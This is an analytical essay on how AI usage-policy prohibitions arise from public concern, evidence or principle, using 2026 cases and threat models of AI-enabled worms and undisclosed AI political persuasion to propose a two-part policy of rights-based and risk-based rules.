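The Pew Research Center ran a similar comparison for AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 American adults, weighted to represent the population, and 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed between August and October 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and their answers represent only the experts who replied.

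Pew asked adults how concerned they were about each of seven problems. For each problem, the table shows the share who were extremely or very concerned and the closest prohibition among those that apply to all of Anthropic's users.

| Concern | US adults | Nearest prohibition in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | Impersonation and fake personas |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | Taking private data or tracking people without permission |
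| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | Creating or spreading disinformation |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | None |
| Less connection between people | 57% | None |
| Job loss | 56% | None |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | Discrimination based on protected attributes |

The three most common worries all have a matching rule, as we would expect if public concern shaped the list. A simpler explanation is that a usage policy can only forbid things that users do. It can forbid one person to impersonate another, but it can't forbid a loss of human connection that comes from millions of people's harmless choices. Job loss is a better test of whether concern shapes the rules, because a developer could forbid customers to replace workers with its model. None does, presumably because saving labour is much of what these companies sell. Public concern is unlikely to produce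 a rule that would cost a developer most of its revenue.

Experts were about as concerned as the public about inaccurate information (70%) and bias (55%), but much less concerned about job loss (25%) and human connection (37%). Pew's list did not include cyberattacks or weapons, so its results can't show whether the public neglects the dangers that safety frameworks single out.

Other surveys suggest that the public does worry about at least one of them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people around the world consistently rank cybersecurity as their top concern about AI, followed closely by manipulation and loss of privacy. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a survey of 122 Germans, who also ranked cybersecurity first. The public may agree with experts partly because the two groups use the same word for different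 things, since someone who worries about cybersecurity may be thinking of a stolen password rather than a model that finds unknown flaws in a browser.

Experts do not agree closely with each other either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of risk they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of the experts, concentration of power by 23.5%, and disinformation and influence by 22.1%. These were the three most common choices. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

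The same study gives some evidence that a risk's prominence affects experts too. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among experts' top concerns but only twentieth in severity, which they rated only for risks in their own field. One explanation the study offers is that experts, like everyone else, respond to how prominent a risk is when it lies outside their specialty.

### Three explanations for a new rule

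Rules can match public concern without being caused by it. A developer or legislature may instead be responding to evidence of real harm, or acting on a principle that does not depend on evidence or public opinion.

| Explanation | When the rule appears | What it covers | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Soon after publicity, even if the evidence is old | Mainly the publicized case | Attention fades or pressure reverses |
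| Evidence of harm | After new evidence, publicized or not | The main routes to the harm | Better evidence that the harm is small |
| Principle | Possibly before any scandal or evidence | The practice wherever it occurs | Little, even when keeping it is costly |

These are tendencies, and one event can supply both publicity and evidence. Three cases from 2026 show how difficult it is to separate them.

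### Sexualized images made with Grok

In early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues had already judged in February 2024 that open models added considerable risk of such misuse. When the EU adopted its AI Act later that year, the practices banned in Article 5 did not include making such images. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize publishing them.

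Any EU ban on AI tools for making these images that followed the Grok scandal would therefore have come roughly two years after researchers described the problem. That delay would suggest that public pressure prompted the ban, since the basic evidence was already available.

But the scandal may also have been new evidence. A person has to find, download and run an open model to use it. A chatbot built into a large social network offers the same ability to everyone there, so the number of attempts, and with it the marginal harm, could rise very quickly. The principle that nobody should sexualize another person without consent would also support a ban, even if only one image existed.

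The order of events is not enough to establish the cause of a ban, but its drafting history would help to separate these explanations. If legislators had proposed it before the images spread, the scandal at most made it easier to pass. The ban's scope would also help. A ban limited to chatbots on social networks would look like a response to the headlines, while one that also covered open models and specialized apps would better fit the evidence from 2024.

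Developers' own rules are slightly easier to interpret. Anthropic forbids making intimate images of people without their consent, but Claude doesn't generate images, so danger from its own pictures can't explain the rule. However, Anthropic also forbids building tools that produce such images, and Claude could help program them, which means the rule does address some marginal harm.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

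The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is the strongest evidence of a developer keeping a rule despite serious consequences. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a contract in July 2025 that made Claude the first frontier AI model on the department's classified networks, and that Anthropic's restrictions ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

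On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to open Claude to unrestricted military use. He threatened that if it didn't, he would invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private companies' production. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This was the first time the government had used that legal power against an American company.

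Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation, ruling that it violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. ConductAtlas concludes that the ruling established that AI safety guardrails are protected speech, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

Public pressure is a weak explanation for Anthropic's refusal to remove the restrictions. The strongest pressure on record came from the government, which wanted them removed. Public support became visible only after the refusal. On 28 February, Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a petition supporting Anthropic. The company may have expected some of this support, and a reputation for firmness could help it attract customers and staff. But ConductAtlas puts the cost at more than $200 million in government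 contracts, and Anthropic could not have known that a court would side with it.

Evidence of harm also does little to explain the restrictions, because no public record shows that the department hurt anyone by using Claude for either purpose. Principle explains them better, though the two restrictions may rest on different grounds. The objection that models are too unreliable to control weapons depends on evidence and should weaken as models improve, unlike the objection that no machine should decide to kill. The company's willingness to accept the loss shows how committed it was to the restrictions, but not which of these reasons was decisive.

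According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI accepted the same contract while claiming identical guardrails, which complicates the account of a firm principle. If that claim was accurate, the dispute may have concerned the wording of the restrictions, or who would interpret them, more than their substance. The contract texts would show whether it did, but they are not public.

Anthropic's usage policy also does not set these restrictions apart from its other rules, even though the company would defend them at a cost of $200 million. The prohibitions that took effect in November 2026 forbid tracking people without consent and putting weapons on autonomous platforms, in the same form as the rules on spam. They do not use the phrases "mass domestic surveillance" or "fully autonomous weapons".

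### The October 2026 policy update

Anthropic published its new usage policy on 8 October 2026. Much of the coverage focused on one line, the ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, put the ban in the headline and mentioned the election rules further down. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the ban. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026) also led with cruelty, although both listed the other changes.

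Not every outlet made this choice. Another Chinese report, 观点新媒体's *Anthropic更新2026年AI使用政策 禁止利用Claude开发武器* (2026), led with the ban on developing weapons, and Rijo, who writes for marketers, led with the ban on fake websites. These six articles are too few to measure press coverage as a whole, and they are not fully independent, since IT之家 was relaying a report from The Verge, which Tech Times UK also cited. One newsroom's judgement about what is interesting can spread to several headlines, much as a belief spreads in a cascade.

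The less prominent changes affect more people than the cruelty rule, which applies only to extreme cases. The policy now explicitly covers software for targeting and fire control, and analyzing already collected data to track someone without consent. Rijo also noticed a change in enforcement that applies to every customer. Anthropic previously said it might act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and now it may act if it suspects a violation.

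Evidence of harm is the best-supported explanation for the weapons and influence rules, which Anthropic linked to its September threat report. The wording on weapons software closely matches the missile-guidance case from Yemen, and IT之家 reported that Anthropic had found several attempts to build software that guides or controls weapons. But the dispute with the Department of Defense had already made military uses of Claude a public issue that year, so publicity may have contributed. Internal drafts from before September would show whether the changes were already under way.

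The cruelty rule is different, because Anthropic has not established that its models can suffer. Public pressure is also an unlikely cause, because the best-known response was ridicule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 66% of the public, but only 41% of AI researchers, wanted immediate regulation of AI systems with subjective experience. But the question concerned government action, not how users should treat a chatbot. Also, 59% of the public thought these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience, so support for regulation may reflect fear as much as sympathy.

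The most plausible explanation is precaution. A company that is unsure whether its models can be harmed may forbid pointless cruelty to them because the ban has few downsides. Tech Times UK reported that Claude will enforce the rule mainly by ending the conversation, which it has been able to do in some cases since August 2025. The rule therefore diverts little effort from enforcement against serious misuse, even though it attracted much of the attention.

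The election rules are a useful test of whether public concern drives policy. In Pew's survey, 50% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on elections, and only 9% expected a positive one. Few experts were optimistic either. Yet Anthropic has loosened its political rules since 2024, partly because users complained that the rules blocked legitimate work. Customers seem to have had more influence than the general public. Shanklin presented the October changes as a tightening ahead of the US midterm elections, but they took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote.

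### What public concern can tell experts

Sunstein later took a harder line against following public opinion, concluding in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". By contrast, a National Academies guide to disputes about risk rejects the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk as misconceived, and argues that experts and laypeople are often solving different problems.

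The AI cases support the guide on one important point, which is that statistics can only count harms somebody has decided to measure. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a fake sexual image of a schoolteacher counts for very little on that scale. People object to such images because someone used the teacher's body and reputation without her consent, not because they overestimate a number of deaths. The scale leaves out that harm.

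Public concern can also show who expects AI to harm them. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, but only 24% of the public did, and 43% of the public expected harm. McClain and colleagues also found large differences among experts. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of the women. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

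All of these people work on AI, so ignorance can't easily explain their differences. Their social position and employer may affect what they notice, what they value or both. A developer that consulted only its own researchers would hear mostly from people who expect to gain. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks from it, so better-informed members of the public are not necessarily less worried.

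Frequent, visible harms can also be large in total. Suppose fake sexual images hurt 100,000 people a year, each as much as losing $1,000 would. The total harm is $100 million a year, the same as the expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. To calculate AI's marginal harm, we would still need to estimate how many victims would have escaped without it. But the public would be right to care as much about the images as about the attack, even if no safety framework mentioned them.

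Public concern is least informative about dangers that few people have heard of or experienced. In the 1980s, the public ranked global warming last of 15 environmental problems. Allen suggested that it ranked low because its effects lay in the future, it had many diffuse causes and no obvious culprit, and most people knew little about it. Automated AI research has some of the same features. If a developer waited for public alarm before restricting it, the damage could already be hard to reverse.

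## How a red line can be derived from a threat model

Developers don't have to wait for public alarm or recorded harm before they write a prohibition. They can start from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI model changes. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage, and to look for bottlenecks where AI would help most. Turning such a scenario into a rule also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and a decision about what to restrict. The full procedure has eight steps:

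1. Name the actors and the harm. "Cybercrime" is too broad to estimate, but "lone hackers releasing a program that spreads by itself and destroys data" is not.
2. Map the pathway by listing everything the actor must do to cause the harm.
3. Find the hardest step, where most attempts now fail.
4. Estimate what the model adds at that step, compared with the baseline.
5. Set a tolerable level of risk, preferably before seeing the estimate.
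6. Weigh the cost to legitimate users.
7. Decide whether to limit the use, the user, the capability or the release.
8. Set a trigger for reviewing the rule.

The hardest step matters so much because an attacker has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attack has two easy steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one hard step with a 5% chance. The whole attack would succeed about 4% of the time. A model that made both easy steps certain would raise this only to 5%, while a model that raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 40%.

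What a developer should limit depends on the threat. Limiting a use works when the purpose is wrong whoever has it. Limiting who can use a capability makes sense when the same help is valuable to some people and dangerous when given to others. If almost nobody has a legitimate need for a capability, the developer can try to remove it or train the model to refuse everyone. Limiting release, such as by keeping the model's weights private, suits capabilities that the developer could no longer control once the model was public.

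### Where the numbers come from

Trials and incident records provide few of the numbers needed to model rare or new threats. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models for AI must therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

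*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the research organization SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack. For one type of ransomware attack on small companies, the paper estimates that without AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $800,000 in damage per success, for an expected loss of about $102 million a year. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the total.

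The researchers then approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test problems. The nine worked alone, discussed their answers in a workshop, and estimated again, a method known as a Delphi study. This one type of attack required up to 50 estimates from each participant, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts for the other eight types of attack.

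The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human estimate of the total increase in risk more than ten times the simulated one. One human expert apparently didn't notice the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large.

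Murray and colleagues estimated with their models that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The method is more useful for locating disagreements because, as one of the researchers explained in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an explicit model shows which factor people disagree about, while a single overall estimate does not. A commenter doubted that Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were very informative about its potential impact, and the researcher agreed that relying on only two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation.

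In biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to predict the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants repeated the forecast for thirteen possible advances in AI and for several safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the median expert put the yearly chance at 1.25%, up from 0.3%. With the same advance, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

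The combined measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but a usage policy can't impose all of them, because DNA screening happens at another company, late in the pathway. Mapping the pathway can therefore show that the best place to stop an attack is outside the developer's control. In that case, lobbying for a law may prevent more harm than adding another prohibition to the policy.

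After estimating risks, a developer still needs a risk threshold to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI companies did not seem to use such limits and instead defined unacceptable systems by their capabilities. The paper distinguishes between using a risk threshold directly to make decisions and indirectly, for example to choose where to set a capability threshold. The indirect approach suits AI better for now, because developers can test a capability before each release but can't redo a months-long expert study each time.

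### Exploits for unknown flaws

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) contains the best published threat model for exploit development. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The model covers economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

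The most concerning actors are individual professional hackers. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and many might be willing to release a worm. Between 1998 and 2005, individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Software has since become much harder to attack, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

To cause this harm, a hacker must find a flaw in widely used software, write an exploit for it, attach code that damages data and spreads itself, and release the worm before most users have fixed the flaw. The hardest step is to develop what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which gives the hacker almost full remote control of a computer, requires no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. The events of 2017 are good evidence that this step is the hardest. Exploits developed by the US National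 Security Agency leaked in April, and attackers used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya within two months. Elite exploits also sell for about $10 million, often to intelligence agencies, which suggests that even governments struggle to make them.

To estimate what AI would add, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). They asked what would happen if open-weight models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months.

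| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without this ability | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance with this ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without this ability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage with this ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the estimates of total damage without the AI ability implausible, since they are about ten times what the historical record implies. They put more weight on a risk model that combines separate estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. This model suggests that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. The top of each group's 90% interval for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the bottom, and only 17 to 21 people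 answered each round of the survey.

Most respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or later. They answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would reach it. An error about timing wouldn't undermine the estimates of harm, because respondents were asked what would happen if models had this ability.

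This example assumes that the tolerable level is an increase of at most one percentage point in the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm. That is a generous limit, since it allows a developer to add $100 million a year in expected losses. California's SB 53 doesn't provide such a limit, because its $1 billion threshold covers the size of an incident, not its acceptable probability. The ability would add about 29 points according to the median expert and 10 according to the median superforecaster. Even if the superforecasters' estimate were ten times too high, the increase would still reach the limit.

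Estimating the cost to legitimate users requires more assumptions. Suppose that unrestricted access would add $3 billion in harm a year, near the middle of the published range on a logarithmic scale. A closed model that refused all exploit work would prevent half of this harm, but would cost 100,000 security workers $5,000 each, or $500 million. Limiting this work to verified users would reduce the cost to $50 million but allow a tenth of the harm that complete refusal would prevent. The table shows each rule's yearly benefit minus its cost.

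| Harm added without a rule | $300 million | $3 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | −$350 million | $1.0 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Allow verified users | $85 million | $1.3 billion | $13.45 billion |

Verified access is worth having in all three columns, so it would still be worth having after a tenfold error in either direction. Refusing everyone does more harm than good in the lowest column but is better than verified access in the highest. The two rules are equally good when the added harm is $9 billion, so verified access is better across most of the published range. These figures leave out the flaws that defenders would fail to find without the model. Including them would strengthen the case for verified access.

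However, verified access would not bring the risk down to the tolerable level. It would prevent only 45% of the added harm, and safeguards would need to prevent 90% by the superforecasters' estimate and about 97% by the experts'. The developer should therefore also not publish the weights of a model with this ability, and should not make the model generally available until tests show that the safeguards are strong enough.

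A temporary limit might also help. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. They expect AI to increase the risk most during that period, but its longer-term effect is ambiguous because defenders will use it too. Their respondents generally thought that a four-month head start for vetted defenders would reduce the risk, but several doubted it was long enough.

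The experts and superforecasters broadly agree about the size of the risk but disagree about who would cause it, which affects the choice of safeguards. Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled hackers, while more capable groups might get around them or steal the model. If most of the danger comes from states, protecting the weights from theft will do more good than verifying customers.

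The rule would need review if anyone released an open-weight model with the same ability, if users began installing fixes much faster, or if a trial measured how many moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits with AI. These triggers are better than a fixed review date. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its capability evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, but a model's abilities can now change greatly in six months.

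### Undisclosed AI in political persuasion

The other candidate is a ban on using AI to persuade people about politics while hiding that they are talking to a machine. Researchers have measured how persuasive models are but have no comparable estimate of the harm from undisclosed AI, so all the figures in this case are assumptions.

The actor is a political operator with $100,000 who is willing to deceive voters. The measurable harm is the number of votes the operator changes. To change votes, the operator must create believable accounts, find an audience willing to talk, and change people's minds, and the effect must last until the election. Judging by the influence operations that developers have exposed, the hardest step is finding an audience.

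Suppose 200,000 people are willing to talk to the accounts. A conversation costs $5 with a paid worker and five cents with a model, and either way it has a 0.5% chance of changing a vote. The operator could afford 20,000 conversations by paid workers, which would change 100 votes. With a model, the operator could talk to all 200,000 people and change 1,000 votes, so the model adds 900.

| Change in one assumption | Votes changed by paid workers | Votes changed by the model | Added by the model |
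|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Conversations ten times as persuasive | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Conversations one-tenth as persuasive | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Ten times as many people willing to talk | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| One-tenth as many people willing to talk | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the audience is small enough, the paid workers could reach everyone who is willing to talk, and the model would have no effect. Making each conversation less persuasive would only reduce the effect proportionally. Evidence about reach is therefore particularly valuable, but most of the experiments have measured persuasiveness.

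If the tolerable level is 500 votes, enough to decide a close local election, the central estimate exceeds it. But the estimate falls below that level if either persuasiveness or the audience is a tenth as large. The estimate also overstates what a disclosure rule would achieve. If half of the 200,000 people would still talk to an account that admitted to being an AI, the model would change 500 votes even if the operator obeyed the rule. An operator who refused to obey could switch to another developer's model.

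Judging the rule by these numbers alone understates the case for it, because it places very little burden on honest users. A campaign has to add one sentence to its messages saying that they come from an AI. It may lose some conversations, but only with people who would not have agreed to them had they known, and it has no fair claim to those people's time. A person who uses a model to improve their own letter to a newspaper would not break the rule. Researchers could still run experiments if participants agreed in advance that they might be talking to an AI.

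In the central example, the operator also deceives 200,000 people about whether they are talking to a person, which is a harm even if nobody changes their vote. Someone might tell a sympathetic stranger about political opinions or personal troubles that they would never type into a campaign's software. The objection to this deception doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is.

The red line should restrict the use rather than the capability, because the capability is ordinary conversation and the deception is wrong whoever attempts it. Developers can also train models to disclose that they are AIs when someone sincerely asks, but this will not stop an operator who copies the model's words into a chat by hand. The rule would need review if new evidence changed the estimates of its effect, or if people came to assume that any unknown account might be a machine, since failing to disclose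 an AI would then deceive fewer of them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known proposal for red lines, did not use a procedure of this kind. Launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, it asks governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It gives examples of possible lines but does not endorse any particular one.

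Both candidates above have close counterparts among the examples. One would prohibit AI systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human. It would apply regardless of audience size or persuasive power, so it protects people from the deception itself. Another covers the use of AI persuasion that demonstrably exceeds the level of human experts to manipulate large populations. Models have already out-persuaded expert debaters in written conversations, so in practice this line would depend on what counts as manipulation.

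The cyber example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws systematically faster than "defensive patching cycles". This is close to the limit on release derived above, and it accounts for defence as well as attack. It could be made measurable by comparing agents' speed with patching times. For flaws that already have a fix, models can now write exploits faster than users install the fix. Halstead and Righetti report a test in which Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available.

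The Call justifies its red lines by how severe and irreversible the harms are, how feasible agreement is, and what precedents exist. It describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. Its precedents include the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states adopted. It does not estimate how much harm a model adds or how much each prohibition would prevent.

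Agreement is weak evidence about marginal harm, because states agree most easily to give up things they don't want. The campaign's organizers report that the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, came up independently at each workshop. But the campaign convened the workshops itself, and many participants presumably already knew the lists in developers' safety frameworks.

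Agreement is valuable because a line that binds every developer can prevent harm that no developer could prevent alone. An attacker refused by one model would have no equally capable model to switch to. The two approaches could therefore be combined, with analysts using threat models to identify which lines would prevent the most harm and diplomats finding out which of those lines governments will accept.

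The Call also says that companies have started to put red lines into practice through their safety frameworks. This stretches its own definition of a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", because a capability threshold usually permits release once the developer has added enough safeguards. The derived rule on exploits is also conditional, while the rule against undisclosed AI comes closer to meeting the definition.

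### Objections to reasoning from marginal harm

Some acts seem wrong regardless of how much the model contributes to them. A developer should not help someone make sexual images of a child, even if the person could easily get the same help elsewhere and the refusal would prevent nothing. Marginal harm therefore can't be the only basis for a list of prohibited uses. But this exception covers only acts that are wrong in themselves. Writing an exploit is usually harmless or useful, so a rule against it needs evidence about consequences. Even for acts that are always wrong, a developer has to decide how much effort to put into enforcement, and the amount of harm prevented is a good guide.

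Sceptics also argue that estimates of rare catastrophes are too uncertain to rank. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) acknowledges substantial disagreement between the two groups but treats the results as the best available estimates of biological catastrophe.

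How far biology ranks above worms depends on which estimate is used. Righetti's central estimate is that AI could add about $100 billion a year in expected losses from engineered epidemics, based on 12,000 deaths. That is ten to a hundred times the $1 billion to $10 billion that AI might add through worms. The forecasting study implies a lower figure for biology. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths adds 1,200 expected deaths, or about $10 billion at the value per death that Righetti's figures imply. That is about the top of the range for worms, though it is a minimum, since such an epidemic could kill many more people.

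Biology therefore probably ranks higher. Developers can make good decisions without a complete ranking if they know whether a rule would still be worth having even if the estimate were badly wrong. Verified access to exploit work would be. If a plausible error would change the answer, as in the persuasion example, developers can prefer rules that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. They can't avoid the uncertainty by refusing to estimate, because any choice of safeguards assumes something about the size of the risk.

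New evidence can also reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results of the 2025 laboratory trial and one another's predictions. Most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. Their closer agreement does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

A more practical worry is that comparisons with rivals will let every developer loosen its safeguards in turn. Williams and Freund describe how this could have happened under a clause in Anthropic's earlier scaling policy that let the company weaken its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They argue that relying on this clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

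Developers can avoid this by judging whether the risk is tolerable against a fixed baseline without modern AI, and comparing their models with rivals' only when they choose safeguards. Approval from outside the product team would also make the comparison harder to abuse. Anthropic's current policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report if the decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk. The policy also commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at a similar cost, so comparison can strengthen safeguards too.

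These measures would not fully solve the problem. If one developer published an open-weight model that could develop elite exploits, a rival might have to relax its own refusals even though the total risk was intolerable. Only a rule that bound both developers could prevent this.

Publishing a threat model may also help attackers, who can learn from it which step is hardest and concentrate their efforts there. Researchers take this risk seriously. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organizers of the 2022 tournament left one question about biological risk out of the main event because of concerns about information hazards. They asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead.

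Zhang and colleagues considered the same problem when they published evidence that models help novices with biology tasks. They acknowledged that the result could draw attention to a dangerous possibility, but argued that hiding the result would make safeguards and access controls harder to develop. Their argument is stronger for general findings, such as the size of the effect, than for details an attacker could use.

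A developer can therefore publish the type of attacker, the general bottleneck, the estimates and the resulting rule, and share the technical details only with regulators and other developers. How much to disclose depends on the subject. Attackers already know that powerful exploits are valuable, so the worm study reveals little by calling them the bottleneck. A detailed account of why attempts to produce a particular pathogen fail could be much more dangerous.

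Developers can derive the short, stable rules that users need from a threat model, even though threat models are long and change whenever models improve. Users don't have to read the threat model, just as drivers don't have to read the accident research behind a speed limit. "Do not hide from people that they are discussing politics with an AI" and "Exploit development requires verified access" are short enough for anyone to follow. When the evidence changes, the developer can usually adjust the verification checks or classifiers without changing either rule. It should still announce large changes in enforcement, because a business may depend on work that the model suddenly refuses to do.

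### A two-part policy

The two worked cases suggest dividing the usage policy into two parts. The rights-based part would cover acts that wrong someone, no matter how little the model contributes. For these rules, the developer would explain who is wronged but would not need to show that the rule prevents a measurable amount of harm. The risk-based part would cover help that is dangerous when given to some people or at some scale. For each of these rules, the developer would publish a summary of the threat, the baseline, the reason for restricting access and the event that would trigger a review.

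| Subject | Rights-based prohibition | Risk-based restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Breaking into a system without permission | Exploit development, allowed for verified users |
| Biology | Helping anyone make a biological weapon | Making pathogens more dangerous in research, allowed for vetted institutions if at all |
| Political persuasion | Hiding from people that they are talking to an AI | Automated persuasion above a set scale, if evidence shows that it adds serious harm |
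| Sexual images | Images of children, or of adults without their consent | None |

Most subjects appear in both parts, because the purpose and the technical help need different rules. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers violates the rights-based rule even if the attack uses a well-known flaw. A security engineer who needs an exploit for an unknown flaw violates no one's rights but still has to apply for access.

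Some existing rules, such as OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling and the companies' restrictions on training rival models, would fit neither part because they seem to serve mainly legal or commercial purposes. They could go in the ordinary terms of service, where users would not mistake them for judgements about severe harm.

The main danger of this division is that a developer could avoid producing evidence for any rule by calling it a matter of rights. This would be harder if the developer had to say exactly whom the act wrongs and whether it would keep the rule after learning that the rule prevented no harm. Unlike a ban on finding software flaws, a ban on undisclosed AI passes this test because each deceived person has a complaint.

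Answering the same questions would have clarified Anthropic's refusal to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic refused because models are too unreliable, the restriction belongs in the risk-based part, and the company should say what level of reliability would lead it to reconsider. If it refused because no machine should decide to kill, the restriction belongs in the rights-based part. People would still disagree about which rights deserve this protection, but they would know what kind of argument could change the rule.

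Dividing the policy in two would also limit developers' power to make exceptions, which their current policies do not confine to the milder rules. Exceptions would apply only to the risk-based part, where a trustworthy user can change the balance of benefit and harm. No customer could buy or negotiate permission to make a biological weapon or to deceive voters about who is speaking to them.
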